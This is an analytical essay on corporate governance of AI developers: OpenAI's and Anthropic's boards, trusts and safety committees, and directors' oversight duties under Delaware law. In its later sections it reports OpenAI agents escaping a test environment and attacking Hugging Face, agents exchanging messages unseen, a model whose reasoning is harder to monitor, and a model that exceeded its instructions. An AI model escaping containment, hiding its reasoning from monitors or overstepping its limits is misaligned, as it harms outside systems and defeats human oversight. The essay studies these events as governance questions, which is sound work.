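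Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer goods company Unilever bought in 2000. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board of 11 directors. Unilever chose two of them, and the other nine chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand.

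For about 20 years the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. The board says that in 2008 it objected to the closing of a factory in Vermont, and that Unilever kept it open.

In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The board objected to sales in the territories Israel has occupied since 1967. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law did not allow Zinger to sell in Israel while refusing to sell in those territories. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement saying the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted that sentence and told NBC News so.

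At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone sold $111 million in shares. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, though the company had also just published disappointing results.

The directors had tried to end Zinger's licence, but in June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with him by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. Unilever then moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, which limited the independent directors to nine years, including years already served. The limit removed Mittal and two others, and the rest resigned rather than sign the new parent's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

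Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt the investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They say the same happened at OpenAI, where the board nearly wiped out the investors, Altman returned, and researchers with a reputation for caution, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start competing companies.

The harm to investors is less clear than this suggests. Fried and Reiter mention that Unilever's chief executive left during the dispute, but the Reuters headline they cite refers to a "GSK debacle" (a failed bid for part of the drugmaker GSK) and to an activist investor's arrival. OpenAI's investors narrowly avoided disaster, and three months later the company was worth nearly three times what it had been a year earlier. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter asking for Altman's return, so their later departures are weak evidence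 that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe.

Another reading of both cases is that the guardians had enough power to start a fight but too little to win it. Ben & Jerry's directors could refuse to renew a licence, but Unilever controlled the business and could give the licensee something better. OpenAI's directors could dismiss a chief executive but could not keep his staff. With less power, neither group would have tried, and with more, both would have got what they wanted at the investors' expense. On this reading, the mission suffered in each case because the guardians misjudged how much power they had.

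### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its arrangement in 2023, after the Ben & Jerry's dispute and a few months before OpenAI's crisis. The guardians are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose purposes match the company's: developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and serving the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of other people the company affects. The trustees hold a special class of stock that pays no dividends and lets them elect directors, but they don't run the company.

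Anthropic chose the first five trustees, including Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees after consulting the company. By January 2026 there were three, none of them an AI researcher: Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the only one left from the original group; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Richard Fontaine, who came from a national security think tank.

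In April 2026 the trust's appointees held four of the board's seven seats. Three came from outside the company: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. The fourth, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president and co-founder. Some decisions, which Anthropic has not made public, may also need either the vote of a director chosen by investors or the support of at least 61% of the board. If so, the trust's four appointees, who made up 57% of the board, could not approve those decisions on their own.

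Fried and Reiter are most interested in a clause they call the "kill switch". A supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and so presumably dismiss the trustees and the directors they appointed. Anthropic has not disclosed how large the supermajority must be. Its legal advisers say the required supermajority grows over time and call the clause a failsafe against the trustees' actions.

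Stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can also go to court to enforce the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that they might sue trustees who cost the company money, but have no reason to sue trustees who permit something unsafe and profitable.

Anthropic filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq on 26 October 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, and the prospectus redistributes this power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, leaving 49.9% to ordinary shareholders. The trust keeps its own special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

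That majority is less secure than it sounds. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust will elect three directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, will elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Before the filing, the trust could fill four seats by itself.

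Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. They would have to act through the directors, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which also describes a separate class of stock that gives employees a vote on limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

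If he is right, a repeat of November 2023 at Anthropic would be more orderly but would probably end the same way. Suppose the trust's three directors and the seventh director voted to remove Dario Amodei. The staff and founders could legally vote to change the trust, so the staff would not need an ultimatum and a job offer from Microsoft to get their way, as OpenAI's employees did.

Under the new structure, outside investors will be unable to force a release that the founders oppose. So the trustees have most influence when they agree with the founders, and the arrangement depends heavily on the founders' judgement. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which may weaken their financial motives, but they could still disagree with a director who thought their model was dangerous.

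### Too weak, or answerable to nobody

Anyone who designs a body of guardians has to decide who can remove them. If nobody can, bad guardians stay in place, but if investors can, they may remove good ones. Fried and Reiter think an investor kill switch handles this problem fairly well. They expect investors to use it mainly when the guardians are being unreasonable, and to leave the guardians alone when humanity is really at risk, out of concern for humanity or fear of public criticism.

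A board's power to refuse matters most when the danger isn't obvious. Suppose a release would earn investors $15 billion but carries a 2% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of harm, of which the investors would bear 1%. The expected harm is $20 billion, so society is better off if the board refuses. The investors' share of that harm is only $0.2 billion, so they gain by removing the board. If the board is wrong and the true chance is 0.02%, the expected harm is only $0.2 billion and refusing is a costly mistake. Because the investors gain by removing the board in both cases, their decision to do so is very weak evidence of who was right.

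The record so far favors the worry that guardians are too weak. They have seriously confronted the people who supplied the money and the work twice, at Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI, and lost both times. Two cases are very few, and quiet wins would not have made the news, as the Vermont factory suggests. But no guardians are known to have stopped a company from doing something highly profitable and kept their positions.

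The worry about accountability is also reasonable, and it grows as the mission gets vaguer. Ben & Jerry's directors had a list of 11 social priorities, mostly about farming, wages and charity, and Fried and Reiter argue that a stand on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside it. The directors relied partly on their broader power to protect the integrity of the brand. OpenAI's mission, which refers to AI that "benefits all of humanity", is broader still. One honest director could read it as a reason to release a model early because it may help doctors, while another could read it as a reason to withhold the model for years.

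Fan and Nguyen compare OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. They begin with ordinary startups, where venture investors take board seats and use them to hire and fire managers. They ask whether companies that write public goals into their structure risk neglecting the rest of their governance, and they propose changing corporate law to require every AI startup's board to have a safety committee. Such a committee would face the same threats from staff and suppliers as OpenAI's directors did, but it could answer that the law required it to act. Employees could not avoid these committees by moving to a rival startup, though they could still go to a large company like Microsoft.

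A safety committee would be easier to defend and to hold accountable if its power were narrow. For example, it might be able to hold back a model for 60 days, and to extend the delay only if an outside tester agreed. The committee could then stop a release without dismissing anyone, which would give staff much less reason to revolt. A committee that used this power badly could waste two months but could not destroy the company.

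The value of even a 60-day hold depends on what competitors do. Fried and Reiter warn that if only one or two companies have guardians, the others will rush to take the opportunities those companies give up for the sake of the mission. A hold gives up less than cancelling a model would, but in a close race 60 days can be enough for a rival to release first, and the chief executive will make that argument to the committee each time.

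## What does the law require of directors who oversee a dangerous technology?

Delaware law already requires directors to watch for some of the dangers their company creates. Under the duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty, they must set up a system that reports to them on legal compliance and the company's central risks, and then monitor what it reports. Directors who fail badly enough may personally have to compensate the company.

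The duty of oversight concerns directors who never asked for a new model's safety test results, or who saw alarming ones and did nothing. It doesn't cover bad decisions. When informed directors with no personal stake choose in good faith, Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule and won't second-guess them, even if the result is a disaster. A board that studied the results, approved the release and turned out to be wrong would almost certainly escape liability.

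### Four cases

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors did not have to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. *Caremark* (1996) changed that. Caremark International, a health care company, had paid doctors who referred patients to it, although federal law prohibited such payments for patients on government insurance. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The two sides settled, so Chancellor William Allen had to decide only whether the settlement was fair.

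Caremark's board had adopted policies against illegal payments and had checked whether staff followed them. Allen thought the directors would probably have won, and he approved a settlement that brought the company no money. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system brings legal problems to their attention. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" to do so would breach this duty. He called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

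The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, an Alabama bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees did not report suspicious transactions by customers who were running a Ponzi scheme. The directors won because the bank had a compliance department that reported to them regularly and nothing suggested that they knew it was failing. The court held that directors breach the duty if they "utterly" fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one and "consciously" fail to monitor it. Liability in either case requires that they knew they were not doing their job, which the court treated as bad faith and a breach of the duty of loyalty.

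*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders could meet this test. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. In 2015 its products infected people with listeria, and three died. Blue Bell recalled everything, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Its managers had received repeated reports of contamination in the years before, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it.

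Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers had kept the board informed about operations. The Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the suit, holding that these facts did not show that the directors themselves had tried to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for an ice-cream company.

In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to the shareholders, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the directors did not discuss it regularly, and employees' safety complaints had no way to reach them. After the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances and treated it largely as a publicity problem. Zurn let the suit proceed on the grounds that the board had no system for monitoring safety and that it had ignored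 the warning of the first crash.

Neither court found that the directors had breached their duty, because judges assume at this early stage that the shareholders' allegations are true. Blue Bell's case then settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing's settlement recovered about 1% of the more than $20 billion the company lost over the grounding of the 737 MAX. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees' concerns, which may have helped passengers more than the money did.

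### Why few claims succeed

Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from damages for carelessness, and most do. They cannot excuse bad faith, so shareholders seeking damages from directors must prove that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties.

The claim also belongs to the company, whose board normally decides whether to sue. To take over the claim, shareholders must persuade a judge that at least half of the directors could not make that decision fairly, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders must do this before they can question anyone under oath, so they rely mainly on board records, which they have a limited right to inspect. Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

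A board can therefore defeat most claims that it had no system by pointing to a few lines in the minutes showing that a committee reviewed safety. The directors in the earlier illustration, who learned very little from management's clean reports, would still pass the Caremark test because they had a reporting system and did not knowingly neglect it. The law gives boards much more reason to set up a safety committee than to make sure it works well.

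### Applying the duty to an AI developer

No Delaware court has yet applied these cases to a frontier AI company. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, calls the oversight framework well developed but untested on AI. He thinks *Marchand* may make claims easier when AI is central to a company's business. Like Blue Bell, an AI developer has one main product, and a serious safety failure could ruin the company.

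But AI also makes it harder to show that directors ignored a warning. Petrin points out that people can't easily foresee what an opaque system will do, and that signs of trouble may be hard to recognise before harm occurs.

An incident in July 2026 shows how the test might apply. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a supposedly isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, reports that staff had noticed agents exchanging messages in May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) heard about any of this.

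Because OpenAI had the SSC, a shareholder claim that the board had no reporting system would probably fail. A claim that the directors ignored warnings would require evidence that the warnings reached them, so the directors would be protected if staff did not pass the warnings on. Blue Bell's directors didn't know about the listeria either, but they had set up no way to find out. The test therefore makes it much harder to hold directors liable when their reporting system failed than when they never had one.

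OpenAI's directors cannot claim ignorance after July. Delaware courts expect directors to respond to red flags "waved in one's face", a phrase Petrin quotes from a 2008 decision. If agents escaped again because the directors had knowingly left the same weakness in place, a legal claim against them would be far stronger.

The managers who hear warnings may also be liable. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, the senior managers who run a company, owe a duty of oversight too. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation on how company law already governs AI, links that ruling to the claims against OpenAI's officers in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by the family of a teenager who killed himself. According to the presentation, the family alleges that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time in order to launch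 before a competitor.

### Does the duty need a law to be broken?

The duty of oversight is strongest where a company is subject to binding rules. Caremark and AmSouth had violated federal law, and food and aviation regulators supervised Blue Bell and Boeing. Directors may choose to take a business risk, but they breach their duty of loyalty if they choose to have the company break the law. Where no safety law applies, a board can more easily describe a danger to the public as a business risk it decided to accept.

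A 2022 case about SolarWinds supports this view. Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software, which thousands of organisations used. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was critical to such a company, but he dismissed the suit because the directors had not allowed the company to break any law, they had given committees responsibility for it, and nothing showed bad faith. He left open whether directors could be liable for a business risk in an extreme case.

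Petrin partly disagrees that the duty depends on specific safety law, arguing that lawsuits by people whom AI has harmed already help define what directors must do. Courts have mostly managed to apply old rules on negligence, defective products and consumer protection to AI. In a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, for example, a federal court found that releasing a chatbot could create a duty to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Once a company has lost such a case, its directors would struggle to defend doing nothing about similar harms.

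In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that harmed a teenager. It awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. Under the argument in the presentation *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, a verdict like this creates legal exposure that a board can't dismiss as ordinary business risk. The verdict makes consumer safety mission critical and so triggers the monitoring duty in *Marchand*.

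This argument is plausible for harms that have already happened to many people. It is weaker for rare catastrophes, because no jury can find a company liable for a disaster that has not occurred. A verdict also does not prohibit the conduct, so Meta's board could regard $4.2 million as a cost of doing business, at least until the verdicts multiplied. Lawsuits will therefore probably make directors monitor how chatbots affect teenagers long before they make them guard against AI systems escaping human control, one of the dangers Toner and McCauley had in mind.

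A case from Canada shows how a specific rule could expand what a board must monitor. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, OpenAI's systems flagged a user in June 2025 for planning gun violence. Its safety team urged the company to tell the authorities, but OpenAI's leaders decided that the threat did not meet the company's internal threshold and closed the account instead. The user later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canada is now considering requiring companies to report such threats. Under such a rule, the decision would have been a matter of legal compliance that the board had to monitor, rather than a judgement the company was free to make.

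California has begun to create rules of this kind, including a law that penalises large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks. Because the companies write the frameworks, they influence how many legal obligations their directors must monitor. Not For Private Gain complains that the framework OpenAI wrote for this law in May 2026 is narrower than the one it had already adopted voluntarily.

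The claim is mostly right. The absence of safety law does not remove the duty of oversight, but it leaves shareholders relying on an extreme case that no Delaware court has yet described in detail. Petrin expects managers' personal fault to matter less over time and company-wide liability to matter more.

### Who can sue?

In an ordinary company, any shareholder who owned stock at the time of the wrong can bring an oversight claim on the company's behalf to recover its losses. If the company profits from a dangerous release while outsiders bear the harm, there may be nothing to recover.

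Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have an added duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit stated in its charter. They satisfy this duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some sensible person could approve. Few people can enforce the duty. People the company harms cannot sue, and stockholders can sue only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring implied a value of about $500 billion, so a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion.

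If a PBC lists its shares on a stock exchange, stockholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A public listing, which many critics see as a threat to a company's mission, would therefore let far more people sue over that mission. But most of them, like the stockholders who can enforce Anthropic's trust, would be more likely to complain about too much caution than too little. The threshold covers only suits about balancing. A claim that directors ignored lawbreaking seems to be an ordinary oversight claim, open to any stockholder.

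| Directors of | Who can sue | What limits the suit |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary company | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf | Bad faith is hard to prove; any damages go to the company |
| A private PBC, over balancing | Holders of at least 2% of the shares | Only large investors and founders qualify |
| A listed PBC, over balancing | Holders of 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less | Directors need only make a defensible choice |
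| A nonprofit | The state attorney general, and in some cases fellow directors | Public budgets and political priorities |

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so a public official must act for the people it exists to benefit. Delaware's attorney general represents those beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets there, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. The Markup (2025) reported that the California attorney general's office reminded OpenAI in December 2024 that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose".

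### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, not to oppose its restructuring, which gave them more influence than they had in 2023. Its first plan, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit to fund work in fields such as health care and education, with no control over the business. After Jennings and Bonta intervened, OpenAI agreed in 2025 that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would control the new public benefit corporation. Each attorney general then obtained written commitments in return for not objecting.

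The main safety commitment departs from ordinary PBC law. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues".

The SSC belongs to the Foundation rather than the PBC. It can halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow, and a contract must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

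The agreement does not define a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not published the contract. The rule clearly covers a decision to halt a dangerous model, but it is less clear whether it covers shortening testing because a rival is about to launch, or spending less on monitoring to buy more computing power.

The Foundation is also a stockholder, with a stake of about 26% when the restructuring closed, and it will get more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this reward could lead the Foundation to favour speed. A conscientious director could even argue that a richer Foundation would do more good, and so reintroduce financial considerations as part of the mission.

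The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, the power to remove them, and a veto over changes such as a new mission or a sale of the company. The Foundation's board can choose to give up this stock. Other stockholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the PBC's board in any 12 months, and the Foundation appoints the replacements.

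Microsoft held about 27% at the time of the restructuring, and employees and other investors held about 47%. If each share carries one vote, removing a director over the Foundation's objection would take about 90% of the shares it doesn't hold, which would require Microsoft's support.

The greater weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. The agreements required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the PBC's board within a year. OpenAI met this requirement in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners, notes that the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. If those nine fail the mission, they must remove themselves from the PBC's board.

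Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was too strong, since the old board had dismissed the chief executive in the name of the mission. But unlike the old board, the new one has nine members who also have a duty to the business.

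### Enforcing the agreements

The California agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and cannot end without both sides' consent. It sets no penalties. Bonta's office must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a weakening of its special stock. The office cannot veto these changes, but the notice gives it time to ask a court to intervene. Foundation directors must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior managers every quarter.

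A court could easily enforce some of the commitments, such as appointing a director or publishing an annual report. Enforcing the mission-only rule would be much harder, because a judge would have to decide what directors had in mind when they approved a release, and directors rarely put a profit motive in writing.

Outsiders have trouble checking even the simpler commitments. When Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of them in early September 2026, it rated OpenAI "compliant" on five. It presumed compliance on another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise, and thought OpenAI might be breaking three, including the mission-only rule. The reviewers are committed critics of the restructuring, but their difficulty in finding evidence doesn't depend on their opinions.

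After the Hugging Face attack, Delaware and California began investigating. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had served an investigative subpoena. California sued the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November 2026.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators detailed information. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson replied that OpenAI had engaged constructively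 with the state and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

The first page of California's complaint cites laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which apply to any company. The state did not sue as a charity regulator. It probably chose these laws partly because they let it seek civil penalties and court-ordered changes without proving what any director knew. If the state wins, other developers in California will have reason to treat the containment of their models as a legal compliance issue, and their directors will have a stronger duty of oversight.

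The complaint names no individual director as a defendant, but the state could still bring a separate claim that the Foundation's directors neglected the mission. To do so, it would need to know what the SSC heard before July and how the committee responded.

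## How has board oversight of safety worked since 2024?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the main safeguard OpenAI's board created after the 2023 crisis. OpenAI has described the committee's powers in stronger terms almost every year. The committee has kept its proceedings confidential, so outsiders have to judge it by its written rules and a few large decisions OpenAI made in 2026.

### From recommendations to a veto

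The board created the committee on 28 May 2024, two days after Toner and McCauley's article appeared. It gave the committee 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could not block anything. Its four directors were Taylor, who chaired it, D'Angelo, Altman, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The other five members were employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment research. Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI, including Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions the committee would review.

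There was a case for having employees on the committee, since they understood the models and most of the directors did not. But the chief executive was also a member, which made the committee a poor place to contradict him.

In September 2024 OpenAI's board replaced most of the members of its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Kolter as chair, alongside D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command. Altman, Taylor and the five employees left the committee. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee, which had made recommendations, would gain the power to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches.

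OpenAI was more cautious, saying that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and that this oversight would include the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Altman sat on the full board, and the wording does not settle whether the committee's four independent directors could have stopped a launch that he and a majority of the board wanted.

The announcement also said the committee had already reviewed the safety tests of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Because the same announcement changed the committee's membership, the previous members, including Altman, probably did that review.

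The new committee would get most of its information from managers. Company leaders would brief it on the tests of each major model, and it would receive regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behaved after release. It would also have "regular engagement" with people from the safety and security teams, which would be useful only if those employees felt free to speak.

### Has the committee ever said no?

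In November 2025, shortly after OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Kolter gave an interview about the committee's work. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most* (O'Brien, 2025) described a four-person panel with the authority to halt releases. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. For example, he said it could "request delays of model releases" until the company had put certain protections in place. The power to request a delay is weaker than the power to halt a release, but he may have been speaking loosely, and the California agreement promises the committee a right of approval.

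Kolter wanted the committee to consider whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon, whether thieves could steal the numerical weights that make a model work, whether an AI agent might leak data after reading a malicious web page, and how chatbots affect people's mental health. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, said he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire people.

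When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

Confidentiality is useful because managers will speak more openly if their doubts about a model stay out of the press, and because test results can reveal weaknesses that attackers could exploit. But the committee could publish the number of releases it has delayed without disclosing those doubts or weaknesses, and that number would be informative.

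Suppose a diligent committee would delay one major release in ten and a docile committee one in a hundred, and an outsider starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the committee has reviewed 12 releases and delayed none, the outsider should think it about 76% likely to be docile. If it has delayed one, the outsider should think it about 78% likely to be diligent. These rates are invented, and a diligent committee might have no delays because it gets problems fixed before anyone proposes a launch date. Still, one published delay would do more for the committee's credibility than another description of its powers.

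### Who decides under OpenAI's own rules

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that governs its models' most dangerous capabilities, a group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "provides oversight of these decisions".

The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. If a model is heading for the Critical level, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

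By September 2026 the press was describing the committee's role in stronger terms. The technology outlet CNMO科技 wrote in a Chinese-language report, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), that the committee had the final say on releasing new models. The OpenAI Foundation said in an announcement that month that the committee "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI".

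| Date | Members | Stated power |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman and five employees | Recommends measures to the full board |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Can delay a release, "along with the full board" |
| October 2025 | Four directors, led by Kolter | Can halt a release; a contract is to give it a right of approval over safety actions |
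| September 2026 | Christiano joins Kolter's committee | Governs safety practices across OpenAI; has the final say on releases, according to CNMO科技 |

A committee that must approve releases can produce different results from one that only oversees managers' decisions, even when the directors are equally careful. If the committee is busy or undecided, a release that needs its approval waits, while one it only oversees goes ahead. The October 2025 agreement suggests that the committee's approval is required, but the contract that would settle the question has not been published.

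### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to which OpenAI could apply the Critical rules. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

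OpenAI released Astra within days. Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here's why it matters* reported that OpenAI judged the model's safeguards to have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, the kind of judgement the committee exists to check.

Managers explained the safeguards for OpenAI's Astra model to the public. *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covers a press call with Amelia Glaese, the vice-president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain, who also works on safety. They said that OpenAI had made Astra harder to misuse for cyberattacks, would monitor it for signs that it had bypassed its safeguards, and would at first offer it only to a limited group. Glaese acknowledged that the new measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

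If the committee did have the final say, it must have approved Astra's release or chosen not to stop it, but outsiders do not know its reasons. CNMO科技 reported on 10 September that Kolter had made no public comment on that summer's safety incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

Those reasons would be worth reading, because one of the issues was difficult. Before answering, modern AI models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which people can read to check what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's safety report on Astra, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Astra can do more of its thinking without writing it down, partly because it passes information through some of its internal layers more than once before it produces each word, a technique known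 as recurrent depth.

Much of what investigators learned about the attack on Hugging Face that July came from reading the agents' chains of thought. Weeks later, OpenAI released Astra, a model whose reasoning people would find harder to read. A careful director could still have voted for the release, since OpenAI had other safeguards and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the amount of hidden computation in Astra was within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a 2023 model. But to weigh the risk, a director would first have had to know to ask about recurrent depth.

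OpenAI was also changing its rules while applying them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, between the company's two statements about Astra's danger level, that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Revising a rule after its first serious use makes sense, because use reveals gaps that nobody noticed on paper. But people who want to launch a particular model are badly placed to decide how safe a model has to be. OpenAI said in 2024 that the SSC would approve the framework for model launches, so the rewrite tests the committee as much as any release does.

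That approval matters more because OpenAI has a separate document for the authorities, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California's and the European Union's AI laws. Where the Preparedness Framework goes beyond those requirements, the directors may be the only people outside management with the power to stop the company from weakening it.

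### The pauses and the shelved model

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing or training repeatedly left the environments meant to contain them and entered outside systems. OpenAI held back its own work at least twice in response.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company slowed down to strengthen its monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards, and gives both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments. In September it paused training again after further incidents. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that it had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within what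 its instructions allowed in internal tests.

These decisions count in favour of self-governance, but they are much weaker evidence about the board. OpenAI presented them as company decisions, and its managers announced the date training restarted. To credit the directors, outsiders would need to know what management had proposed. The directors would deserve credit if managers wanted to resume after a week and the committee insisted on two, but not if managers settled on two weeks and told the committee afterwards.

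| Decision in 2026 | What the public can see | The board's most likely part |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Astra | Managers explained it; the committee could have stopped it | Approved it, or did not object |
| August pause and restart | Company statements and a press call by managers | Informed; possibly consulted |
| September pause | Company statements and press reports | Not known |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Press reports citing internal tests | Not known; the committee had the power to require it |

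The last column is a judgement from the written rules, and a single published set of minutes could overturn it.
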